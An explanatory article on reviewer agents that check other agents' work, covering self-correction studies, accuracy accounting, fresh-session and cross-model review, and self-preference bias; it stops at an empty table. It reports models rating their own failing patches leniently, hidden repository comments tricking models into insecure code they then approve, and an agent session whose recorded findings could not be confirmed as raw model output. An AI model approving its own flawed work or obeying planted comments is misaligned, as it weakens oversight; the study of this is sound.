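# Independent reviewer agents that detect and correct errors in multi-agent AI systems

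## What a reviewer agent is and how its work is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it a task, tools such as a code runner or web search, and permission to take many steps without a person approving each one. The model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results its tools have returned. The only other information it can use is what it learned in training.

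A multi-agent system divides a job among several agents, which may be different models or copies of one model with different instructions. The agents pass text to one another, so one agent's mistake becomes input for the next. A reviewer agent is a separate model call or agent that tries to catch mistakes before the next agent receives them. It checks the output of the worker agent, the one that does the task, without sharing the context in which the worker did it. Code review and scientific peer review also rely on a checker who did not do the work. This is unusually easy to arrange with language models, because a developer can get a checker with all of the worker's abilities by opening a fresh session, a new context that contains nothing of the conversation that produced the work.

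It is less clear that the benefit comes from separating the reviewer from the worker. A reviewer costs money that could instead have paid for the worker to have more time or more attempts.

### The review loop

The worker finishes a piece of work, called the artifact, such as a patch to a program, an answer to a mathematics problem or a report, and sends it to the reviewer. The reviewer reads it and returns a verdict, usually with a critique that lists the faults it found. If the reviewer accepts the artifact, the system delivers it. If the reviewer rejects it, the worker revises it using the critique, and the system either delivers the new version or sends it back for another review. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the same loop as initial response, feedback and refinement. Some papers call the reviewer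 a "critic" or an "auditor".

The reviewer may pass a faulty artifact or reject a sound one. The worker may ignore a valid critique, replace one error with another, or abandon a right answer because of a bad critique. Further rounds of review and correction eventually stop helping. In *CRITIC* (2023), an early system in which a model checked its answers with outside tools, two or three rounds of correction brought most of the benefit.

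### Design choices

Developers first have to decide what the reviewer sees. It can get the artifact alone, the artifact with the original request, or the whole trajectory, which includes every message, tool call and intermediate step that led to the artifact. Without the request, a reviewer cannot tell whether a faultless program solves the right problem. The trajectory can reveal a skipped test or an invented result that the artifact does not show, but it also contains the worker's reasons for thinking the work was fine. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, suspects that this material anchors the reviewer to decisions already made. The trajectory is also much longer. Song puts a typical production session at 50,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of one), and the artifact at 5,000 or fewer.

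The reviewer may be the same model as the worker or a different one. Using a different model is called cross-model review. Brilliant (2026) argues on theoretical grounds in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* that if the worker and reviewer fail on the same inputs, the reviewer's approval carries little evidence. A reviewer that accepts 99% of wrong answers supplies at most 0.014 bits of evidence when it accepts an answer, whereas a full bit would double the odds that the answer is right. When several approvals depend on the same blind spot, those after the first add almost no evidence. Brilliant expects a different model to share fewer blind spots and a fresh context to remove some of them. The argument does not establish how common shared failures are, but *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, provides some evidence. Models acting as checkers in that study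 favored their own answers over other models' answers, and on average favored them more strongly when the answers were wrong.

A reviewer without tools can only read and reason, but one with a code runner can execute the program, and one with a search engine can look up a claim. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that correction works when reliable outside feedback of this kind is available. They also warn that several studies made an unfair comparison by giving web search only to the checking stage, although it could have improved the first answer just as well. Gains in those studies may therefore come from the search engine rather than the review.

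Most reviewers check the artifact once it is complete. Others check each step as the worker goes, which can stop an error before later steps build on it but takes more calls and requires judging unfinished work. Reviewers also differ in their authority. An advisory reviewer attaches comments, and the worker or a person decides what to do with them. A blocking reviewer holds the artifact back until it passes review, so its mistakes do more harm, because every wrong rejection forces a delay or a needless revision.

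### Why researchers came to distrust self-checking

The simplest check is to ask the worker, in the same conversation, to review its answer. Early studies reported large gains from this, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of those gains depended on the answer key. The experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Without the key, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math word problems (the GSM8K benchmark) fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense also fell, from 75.8% to 38.1%.

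Other reported gains came from a weak first prompt. On a sentence-writing task, the prompt to revise stated requirements that the first prompt had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi and colleagues reached much the same conclusion the following year after reviewing the wider literature. In general tasks, they found no convincing case of a model correcting itself using feedback it had produced from a prompt alone. Models did succeed when checking an answer was far easier than producing one, when they had reliable outside feedback, or when they had large-scale training in correction. The review identified feedback as the bottleneck, because models could usually improve an answer when reliably told what was wrong with it.

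That leaves two explanations for a missed error. The model may be unable to recognize it, or it may be able to and fail to do so in its own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing an identical error in two positions, once inside the model's own reply and once in the user's message, and then letting the model continue. The "self-correction blind spot" compares how often the model still reached the right answer:

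blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. Tsui measured an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Appending the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, which shows that the models already had the ability to correct themselves. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because the median example in the ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined contains no sign of anyone noticing and fixing a mistake.

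The 64.5% figure is some evidence for moving review into a fresh session, and people often cite it for this, but it comes from errors that the experimenter inserted. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these, so changing the speaker helped much less. Adding the word "Wait" also complicates the case for reviewers, because it recovered most of what a change of speaker recovered, without a second agent.

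### What changed with reasoning models

Most leading models are now reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Tsui found that their blind spot is small and sometimes negative, meaning they recover slightly better from an error in their own reply than from the same error in someone else's text. The original explanation for poor self-checking therefore does not apply well to them.

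However, models recover from a mistake mid-solution more easily than they overturn an answer they have already reached. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that the reasoning after the first candidate answer mostly confirms it. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), post-answer checking by DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format, while checking by QwQ corrected none and made three right answers wrong. *FoE* (2026) studied reasoning models that write further solutions after their first. Within the first solution, 67.1% of the model's responses to its own errors were true corrections. In the later solutions, 64.2% were fake corrections and 31.1% were refusals to correct.

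Explicitly asking a model to revise its answer helps little on some tasks. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave models and people the same questions and asked both to revise their answers. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the average human annotator's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. None of the five models in the main experiment did significantly better by revising than by answering again from scratch. Tests on two GPT-5 models showed the same pattern.

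Other results are mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models, including some reasoning models, on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal inference. On the causal questions, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 213 wrong answers and changed 49 right ones to wrong. On GSM8K it corrected 27 and spoiled 31, but a length limit had cut off many of its solutions on that benchmark.

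Part of the spread seems to come from how easily an answer can be checked. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that self-correction removed about two thirds of errors, averaged over five models, on logic puzzles in which a model can test a proposed solution line by line. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these puzzles rose from 97% to 100%. On expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right but 9.3% from right to wrong.

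Results from late 2026 show that review can also both correct and introduce errors in frontier models. In *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), thirteen models chose between computer-system designs using evidence from a flawed simulator, then reviewed their choices. The review helped the strongest models return to sound choices they had wrongly abandoned, but introduced new errors in several of the others.

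*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) links the small gains that strong models get from verification to the checking they already do unprompted while solving. If so, the remaining errors are ones the model's own checks missed, and asking the same model to check again in the same context is the least promising way to find them. Whether a fresh session or another model would catch them has to be tested separately.

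### Measures of a reviewer

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags. Where the artifact is a single answer, it is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects. Precision runs the other way: of everything the reviewer flagged, it is the share that points to a real error. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer can reach a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything, which is why a detection rate alone says very little. Many papers combine two of the measures into one score, F1:

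F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It doesn't count correct work that the reviewer rightly accepts, and it measures only the reviewer's verdicts, not whether anyone fixed the errors.

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many errors there were. For mathematics problems, they can use the answer key. Nobody has a complete list of the errors in code or documents, so experimenters often plant errors on purpose. Song planted five in each of 30 artifacts and counted a finding as correct if its location, wording and error type matched a planted error closely enough. If the reviewer reports a real error that nobody planted, this scoring counts it as a false alarm, so measured precision is too low. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes on its own.

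A second group of measures covers what happens after the reviewer gives its verdict. Uptake is whether the worker changes its output in response to a critique. A revision that corrects a wrong output is a repair, one that makes a correct output wrong is damage, and one that replaces one error with another is a miscorrection. If uptake is low, the output changes little even when the reviewer detects most errors.

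### From the reviewer's errors to final accuracy

Five numbers determine what one round of review does to accuracy. Let *a* be the worker's accuracy before review, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false-rejection rate. Let *p* be the chance that a rejected wrong answer ends up right, and *d* the chance that a rejected right answer ends up wrong. If accepted answers stay as they are, then

final accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)·*r*·*p* − *a*·*f*·*d*

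The middle term counts repairs. It multiplies the wrong answers by the share of them that the reviewer rejects, then by the share of those rejected answers that the worker corrects. The last term counts damage the same way, using right answers that the reviewer rejects and the worker then makes wrong. The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of answers for which all five numbers have been counted.

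A hypothetical reviewer with *r* = 0.6, *p* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5 catches most errors and rarely rejects good work. The example below applies it to 1,000 tasks, first with a worker that gets 60% right and then with one that gets 90% right.

| | Worker at 60% | Worker at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 240 | 60 |
| Repairs | 120 | 30 |
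| Right answers before review | 600 | 900 |
| Right answers rejected | 60 | 90 |
| Damage | 30 | 45 |
| Precision | 80% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 88.5% |

The reviewer raises the weaker worker's score by 9 points and lowers the stronger worker's by 1.5, though it behaves identically in both columns. The stronger worker makes few errors for the reviewer to catch and gives many right answers that the reviewer can make wrong. For the same reason, precision is half as high with the stronger worker, so precision figures from two studies are hard to compare unless their workers were about equally accurate.

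Review breaks even when repairs equal damage, and helps when

(*r*·*p*) ÷ (*f*·*d*) > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

For the invented reviewer, the left side is 0.3 ÷ 0.05 = 6, so the break-even point is a worker accuracy of 6/7, or about 86%. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition with *r*·*p* merged into a single correction rate and *f*·*d* into a single corruption rate. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) derives it for a model that repeatedly revises its own answer. The right side rises from 3 for a worker at 75% accuracy to 19 for a worker at 95%. At 95%, a reviewer whose rejections ruin more than about 5% of right answers lowers accuracy even if every wrong answer gets fixed.

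In practice the strong worker's case is probably worse than the table suggests, because *r* is unlikely to stay constant. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, tested three models as checkers, and all three found errors more easily in the weakest model's work than in the work of the two stronger ones. So as workers get stronger, the detection rate tends to fall while the requirement rises.

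The experiment by Tao and colleagues also shows how much the outcome depends on *p*. They told each model truthfully whether its answer was right or wrong, like a reviewer that is always correct but gives no explanation. Each question had four options, so guessing among the remaining three would have fixed a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%. Mistral-Large fixed only 17.1%, worse than guessing, and changed 2.2% of the answers it had been told were correct. Even with perfect detection, its accuracy rose by only 2.6 points, from 75.0% to 77.6%.

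Many published studies report only accuracy before and after review, which hides how many wrong answers were repaired and how many right answers were damaged. In Huang and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Reitich showed that this result fits anything from no repairs and 8 cases of damage to 9 repairs and 17 cases of damage. We therefore can't tell from those totals whether GPT-4 was bad at fixing errors, or good at fixing them but too ready to change right answers.

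The assumption that an answer changes only after a rejection can also fail, because some systems ask the worker to revise whatever the verdict. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, so some corrections came without detection. For such systems, Reitich's two merged rates are safer because they are counted directly from the answers before and after revision.

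### The extra computation in a review

Every review adds at least one model call, and every rejection adds another for the revision. If a system with a reviewer outperforms a single unreviewed pass, the improvement may come from the reviewer's independence or from the extra computation alone.

The obvious alternative to a reviewer agent is a majority vote, also called self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers sampled from one model, without any review. Huang and colleagues compared it with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticized one another's answers to GSM8K problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Two rounds of debate, which used nine responses, reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

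Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims that correction beats other methods to compare it with strong alternatives that use similar compute. An equal-budget comparison may give the system with a reviewer and the alternative the same number of tokens, the same number of calls or the same amount of money. The unit can matter, since one call that reads a long trajectory may use more compute than several short answers.

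If a reviewer beat a majority vote that used the same amount of computation, that would show that review is a good use of computation. To show that independence is the reason, a reviewer in a fresh session would also have to beat the same model taking a second look with the full conversation in its context, again with equal computation. A plain majority vote needs answers that match exactly, so patches and reports need a different baseline, such as a longer first attempt.

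## The same model reviewing in a fresh session

In Song's Cross-Context Review experiment, which first appeared in March 2026, one model reviewed the same artifacts both in the conversation that produced them and in a fresh session. Each of these reviews takes one call, so an extra call could not explain a better score in the fresh session. Song calls the method Cross-Context Review when the fresh session receives only the artifact.

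The first version of the paper reported that this method beat all three alternatives in the experiment. After Song corrected the analysis, the method significantly beat only one, a repeated review in the original conversation. That comparison provides little evidence about fresh sessions.

### The four conditions

Claude Opus 4.6, a leading Anthropic model of early 2026, wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model then planted five errors in each: a false fact, an internal contradiction, something that would fail in real use, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, one error made a calculator of Korean business days exclude Sundays but not Saturdays.

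Opus 4.6 reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions:

- **Same session:** the model gets the review prompt in the conversation where it wrote the artifact.
- **Same session, repeated:** after one such review, the model gets a prompt to check again from the beginning and to focus on parts it did not point out before.
- **Fresh session with the request:** a sub-agent sees the user's original request and the artifact.
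- **Fresh session, artifact only:** the reviewer sees nothing but the artifact.

All the prompts listed five things to check, which matched the five types of planted error. The reviewers therefore had more guidance than they would get in ordinary use.

No two conditions differ only in whether the reviewer sees the production conversation. A reviewer given only the artifact in a fresh session sees neither the conversation nor the user's request. The fresh session with the request is a closer match for the same-session review, because the reviewer knows the request in both, though the prompt's wording and the sub-agent setup still differ. Comparing the two fresh sessions mainly tests the effect of the request, and comparing the single and repeated same-session reviews tests the effect of a second review.

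### How findings were matched to planted errors

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a follow-up from October that mainly tests other models as reviewers, gives the scoring rule in full. A program compared each finding with every planted error in the artifact and added up points:

score = location points + 4 × (share of the error's keywords that appear in the finding) + 1 if the error type matches

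A finding earned 3 location points for naming the exact line and 1 for naming a line within five lines of it. The program assigned the finding to the planted error with the highest score, if that score was at least 2. It credited each planted error once per review and counted unmatched findings as false alarms.

The rule can accept wrong findings and reject valid ones. A comment on the right line scores 3 and passes even if it describes a different problem. A finding with the right error type but no matching line must contain a quarter of the keywords to pass, and the keywords were largely Korean. In the first run, 20 of the 30 artifact-only reviews were in English, while reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean, so the program may have missed valid findings from the fresh sessions. Song did not check the matches by hand.

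### The corrected results

The table gives averages over the runs that Song kept. The p-values are for comparisons between each condition and the artifact-only review, and are adjusted for the number of comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

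| Condition | Precision | Recall | F1 | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | – |
| Same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Fresh session with the request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Same session, repeated | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

The October paper adjusts for nine comparisons instead of three, which raises the p-values to 1.00, 0.228 and 0.011. The conclusion stays the same.

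The artifact-only reviewer scored 1.5 points higher on F1 than the same-session reviewer because it raised fewer false alarms; its recall was slightly lower. The fresh reviewer that had the request scored 3.3 points lower on F1 than the same-session reviewer. This second comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the conversation, and its result goes against the idea that removing the conversation helps.

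The gap between the two fresh sessions is larger, at 4.8 points, and narrowly misses statistical significance. Withholding the request may therefore matter more than withholding the conversation. Song suggests that a reviewer without the request must judge the artifact on its own merits instead of checking it against stated requirements. The experiment does not test that explanation, and the sub-agent setup could also have lowered the score.

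The significant result is the fresh-session review's lead over the repeated same-session review. But for the repeated review, the model was prompted to focus on parts it had not mentioned before. A model that follows this instruction will leave out errors it has already reported, which lowers the repeated review's score. A single same-session review also scored higher than the repeated one, so the result is better evidence against this kind of repeated review than for a fresh session.

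Pooling the findings of both passes removes that handicap. In the first run, the same-session review and its repetition together matched 53 of the 150 errors. Two artifact-only reviews, which also take two review calls, together matched 45 to 64, depending on which runs Song paired. Since 53 falls within that range, these figures are not clear evidence that a fresh session makes better use of the calls.

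### What went wrong in the first version

The first version reported F1 scores averaged over three runs, but its p-values came from the first run alone. They were 0.008 against the same-session review, 0.004 against the fresh session with the request, and below 0.001 against the repeated review.

| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
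| Same session | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| Fresh session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, repeated | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Even the advantage that survived the correction comes mostly from run 1, the only run in which the artifact-only review came first. The same-session review scored higher in run 2, and both the fresh session with the request and the repeated review scored higher in run 3. Averaged over runs 2 and 3, the artifact-only review scored 24.4%, the fresh session with the request 23.9% and the repeated review 23.2%.

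The artifact-only reviewer matched 56 planted errors in the first run, 37 in the second and 29 in the third, with the same model and artifacts. That variation is much larger than the differences between the conditions' averages.

Song ran the reviews through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A later audit of the records also found that the session managing them had copied the results into files without keeping the raw output. In the third same-session run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output and excluded the run.

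This was also the lowest-scoring of the three same-session runs. Without it, the same-session average rises from 24.6% to 27.1%, and the unadjusted p-value for the comparison between same-session and artifact-only review rises from 0.021 to 0.26. Song describes the remaining records for all four conditions as unverified rather than clean.

### Errors that the reviewer missed

Even the artifact-only reviewer, the best condition, missed almost three quarters of the planted errors. It caught 48% of the false facts and 37% of the contradictions, but only 19% of the omissions, 19% of the passages a reader could misunderstand and 13% of the problems that would appear in real use. Its F1 was higher on code (40.7%) than on tutorials (24.5%) or presentation scripts (20.7%).

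The overall figure depends heavily on the program that matches findings to errors. In Song's *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 artifacts again, and the findings were scored by a more tolerant program, which stripped Korean word endings before comparing keywords and accepted approximate matches. A single artifact-only review now found 52.9% of the errors (recall), with an F1 of 37.6%. Song attributes the rise to the program, because rescoring the original reviews gave comparable values.

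In the same paper, pooling two independent fresh reviews raised recall from 52.9% to 62.0% but lowered precision from 29.7% to 16.8%, and F1 fell to 26.3%. Precision fell partly because the scoring penalized duplicate reports of the same error. Without duplicates, the paper's averages imply a smaller drop, from about 34% to 24%.

Song concludes that one round of review is best, because a reviewer in a later round is under pressure to report something new and invents problems. This pressure cannot explain the result for two fresh reviews, since the second reviewer had no information about the first. A simpler explanation is that each review adds its own false alarms, while many of its correct findings repeat the other's.

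Keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of three fresh reviews raised F1 to 39.3%. This was 1.7 points higher than a single review but took three times as many calls.

Giving the reviewer more context did not help either. In another variant, a new session of the worker model answered the reviewer's questions, and a second reviewer saw the answers along with the artifact. Recall rose to 60.7%, but false alarms rose by 62% and F1 fell to 30.3%. In a pilot, some reviewers criticized the answers instead of the artifact. Song changed the prompt to forbid this, but false alarms fell only slightly.

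### Three possible mechanisms

Three common explanations for why a fresh session might help are anchoring, self-preference, and long-context degradation. Anchoring is the tendency to stick with an earlier answer or decision because it is in view. Self-preference is the tendency to rate one's own output above equally good output from others. Long-context degradation is a decline in performance as the context gets longer.

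Song's design cannot separate the effect of removing earlier decisions from the effect of shortening the context, because opening a fresh session does both. Self-preference could also persist, since the reviewer is still the model that wrote most of the text and may favor its own style. Testing for self-preference requires either a different reviewer or work by other models.

The experiment also left little opportunity for anchoring. Opus 4.6 planted the errors in separate sessions, so the conversation that produced an artifact contained no reasoning in favor of its mistakes. When a worker makes an error by itself, the conversation may contain a whole argument for it, and removing that conversation could help more. Long-context degradation probably had little effect too, since each artifact came from a fixed prompt rather than a long working session.

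If anchoring hid particular errors from the same-session reviewer, a fresh reviewer should find different ones. One indirect test is how much the reviews overlap, which Song measured as the share of errors found by either review that both found. Two artifact-only reviews overlapped by 52.2% on average, while an artifact-only review and a same-session review overlapped by 59.9%, so changing the context did not noticeably change which errors the model found.

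A simpler task gives clearer evidence of anchoring. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then asked for a final answer, with the first one either visible or replaced by "xx". Some prompts also included advice that supposedly came from another model. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted its choice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%.

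Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the model was just copying the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even, an easy question, and sometimes presented a wrong answer as its own. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer. A visible answer therefore makes a model less likely to change its answer, but the model still takes the question into account. These rates do not show that hiding the answer makes a review more accurate, since some of the extra changes made when it is hidden may have been for the worse.

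There is also evidence that a model's earlier replies can mislead it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared the same conversations with and without the model's previous replies. It gives examples, including with GPT-5.2, in which errors in those replies carried over into later ones. A fresh session removes this source of error regardless of the conversation's length.

### Self-attribution bias in code review

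The strongest support for fresh sessions comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, keeping the work the same and changing only where it appeared. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge an action more favorably when the conversation implies that the model took it.

In the code-correctness test, models wrote patches for real software issues from the SWE-bench benchmark and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. The code-correctness test compared three formats. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single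 reply.

AUROC measures how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

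The bias was strongest when models judged their own work. When the patches came from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented them as the reviewer's own. A developer who tests a reviewer only on other models' code could therefore overestimate how well it will review its own code.

Khullar and colleagues also hid comments in code repositories to trick the models into writing insecure code. When this worked, they asked the model whether to approve its patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a bad patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

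Stating who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, average ratings typically varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the reviewer, another model or nobody as the author. In an online discussion of the study, *Self Attribution Bias When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, Khullar said that models showed very little leniency toward their own patches in the baseline. This suggests that a fresh session removes most of this bias without a change of model.

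The finding fits the blind spot that Tsui measured in self-correction. It does not contradict the small difference Song found, because Khullar and colleagues asked for an overall rating of work the model had produced, while Song asked reviewers to locate errors planted afterward. The self-attribution tests also used single actions rather than long agent sessions. One commenter asked how much of the effect came from the process that led to the work and how much from seeing the same content twice, and the study does not settle this.

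### Self-preference in a fresh session

A fresh session does not hide a model's style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could recognize their own text with some accuracy. After further training, models that were better at recognizing their own text also favored it more strongly.

Some of the measured self-preference may be accurate judgment, since a strong model that rates its own answers above a weak model's is often right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared earlier findings with a baseline that accounts for the evaluator's quality, and only 51% of those findings remained statistically significant.

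*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, and all ten scored the sets on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. Overall self-preference was essentially zero after the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that each put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores.

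A bias returned when the sets were labeled with an author. Sets labeled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and sets labeled as another language model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Khullar and colleagues found almost no effect from stated authorship in code review, possibly because judging whether a patch works is less subjective than judging a story plan. Leaving authorship out of the review prompt avoids the problem in either case.

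Self-preference has also appeared in technical work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured it with a ratio, where values above 1 indicate self-preference. On a coding benchmark, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judges recognized as their own.

*QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes mathematical proofs, reports that when one session wrote and checked a proof, it tended to accept its own flawed arguments. In their earliest attempts, the developers had checked proofs in a separate call to the same model. That checker couldn't see the proof-writing conversation, but it still often missed subtle flaws. These problems led the developers to make the checking stage more independent. The paper gives no error rates for either setup.

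## A different model as the reviewer

A reviewer that is the same model as the worker may share its blind spots even in a fresh session, because its training is unchanged. In an October 2026 paper, Song tested cross-model review on the same 30 artifacts by Claude Opus 4.6, so the results can be compared with those of the same-model reviews.

### Dimensions of independence

Song distinguishes four kinds of reviewer independence. A reviewer has context independence if it cannot see the conversation that produced the work, and temporal independence if it reviews the work once, with no memory of earlier rounds. It has structural independence if it is not subordinate to the worker, since subordination could make it deferential. It has model independence if it is a different model from the worker, usually from another developer. Information restriction, which withholds the user's request from the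 reviewer, is a separate setting that developers can combine with any of the four.

Model independence in this sense says nothing about whether the two models make different errors. Only measurement can settle that.

Song used three outside reviewers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Song ranks as top-tier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed every artifact three times with the request and three times without it, always in a fresh session. Adding the four same-model conditions from the earlier experiment brought the total to ten conditions and 900 sessions. The analysis excludes the same-session run of doubtful origin and 14 cross-model sessions that failed.

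| Reviewer in a fresh session | F1 with request | F1, artifact only | Recall with request | Recall, artifact only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | 38.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | 24.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the worker's model) | 23.8% | 28.6% | 21.8% | 27.1% |

None of the six cross-model conditions differed significantly in F1 from the artifact-only review by Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 3.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 when both saw only the artifact. That gap could be noise or a real advantage that 30 artifacts are too few to confirm. GPT-5.4 found more planted errors but also raised more false alarms. When given the request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below even the same-session review by Opus 4.6 (27.1%), so using a different model doesn't guarantee a better review.

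The results differed by type of work, which the averages don't show. On code, the artifact-only review by Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 of all ten conditions. On technical tutorials, all six cross-model conditions (30.1% to 42.1%) beat all four same-model conditions (17.4% to 24.5%). Song did not test these differences for significance.

An outside reviewer also has its own knowledge gaps. A keyword search attributed 9.4% of the cross-model false alarms to such gaps, and most of these were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist.

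### Pairing two reviewers

Two reviewers with similar scores can still be worth combining if they find different errors. In the first run, when each reviewer saw only the artifact, Opus 4.6 matched 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they matched 85, an overlap of 41.2% (35 ÷ 85).

The mixed pair matched 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 matched 42.7%. Both pairs use two calls, and the difference is significant (adjusted p = 0.006). However, this comparison uses the most favorable runs for each pair. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus 4.6 reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%.

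Most of the mixed pair's lead over two Opus 4.6 reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer on these artifacts, whether or not its errors differ from the worker's. Its single review in the first run matched 64 errors, as many as the two Opus 4.6 reviews combined. Song therefore also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, on the 29 artifacts where no session had failed. The mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3).

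Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors matched only from 56.7% to 58.0%. Song also reanalyzed public results from ReaLMistake, an older benchmark of error detection, and found that a mixed pair caught only 0.5 points more than two same-model reviews, which was again not a significant difference.

### Separating difference from ability

Song's experiment had only one worker model, so it could not show whether GPT-5.4 would have been just as useful reviewing its own work. A better test has two models each review their own work and the other's. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run code, and returned a final program, which could be the draft unchanged. Hidden tests decided whether that program was correct.

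| Worker | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
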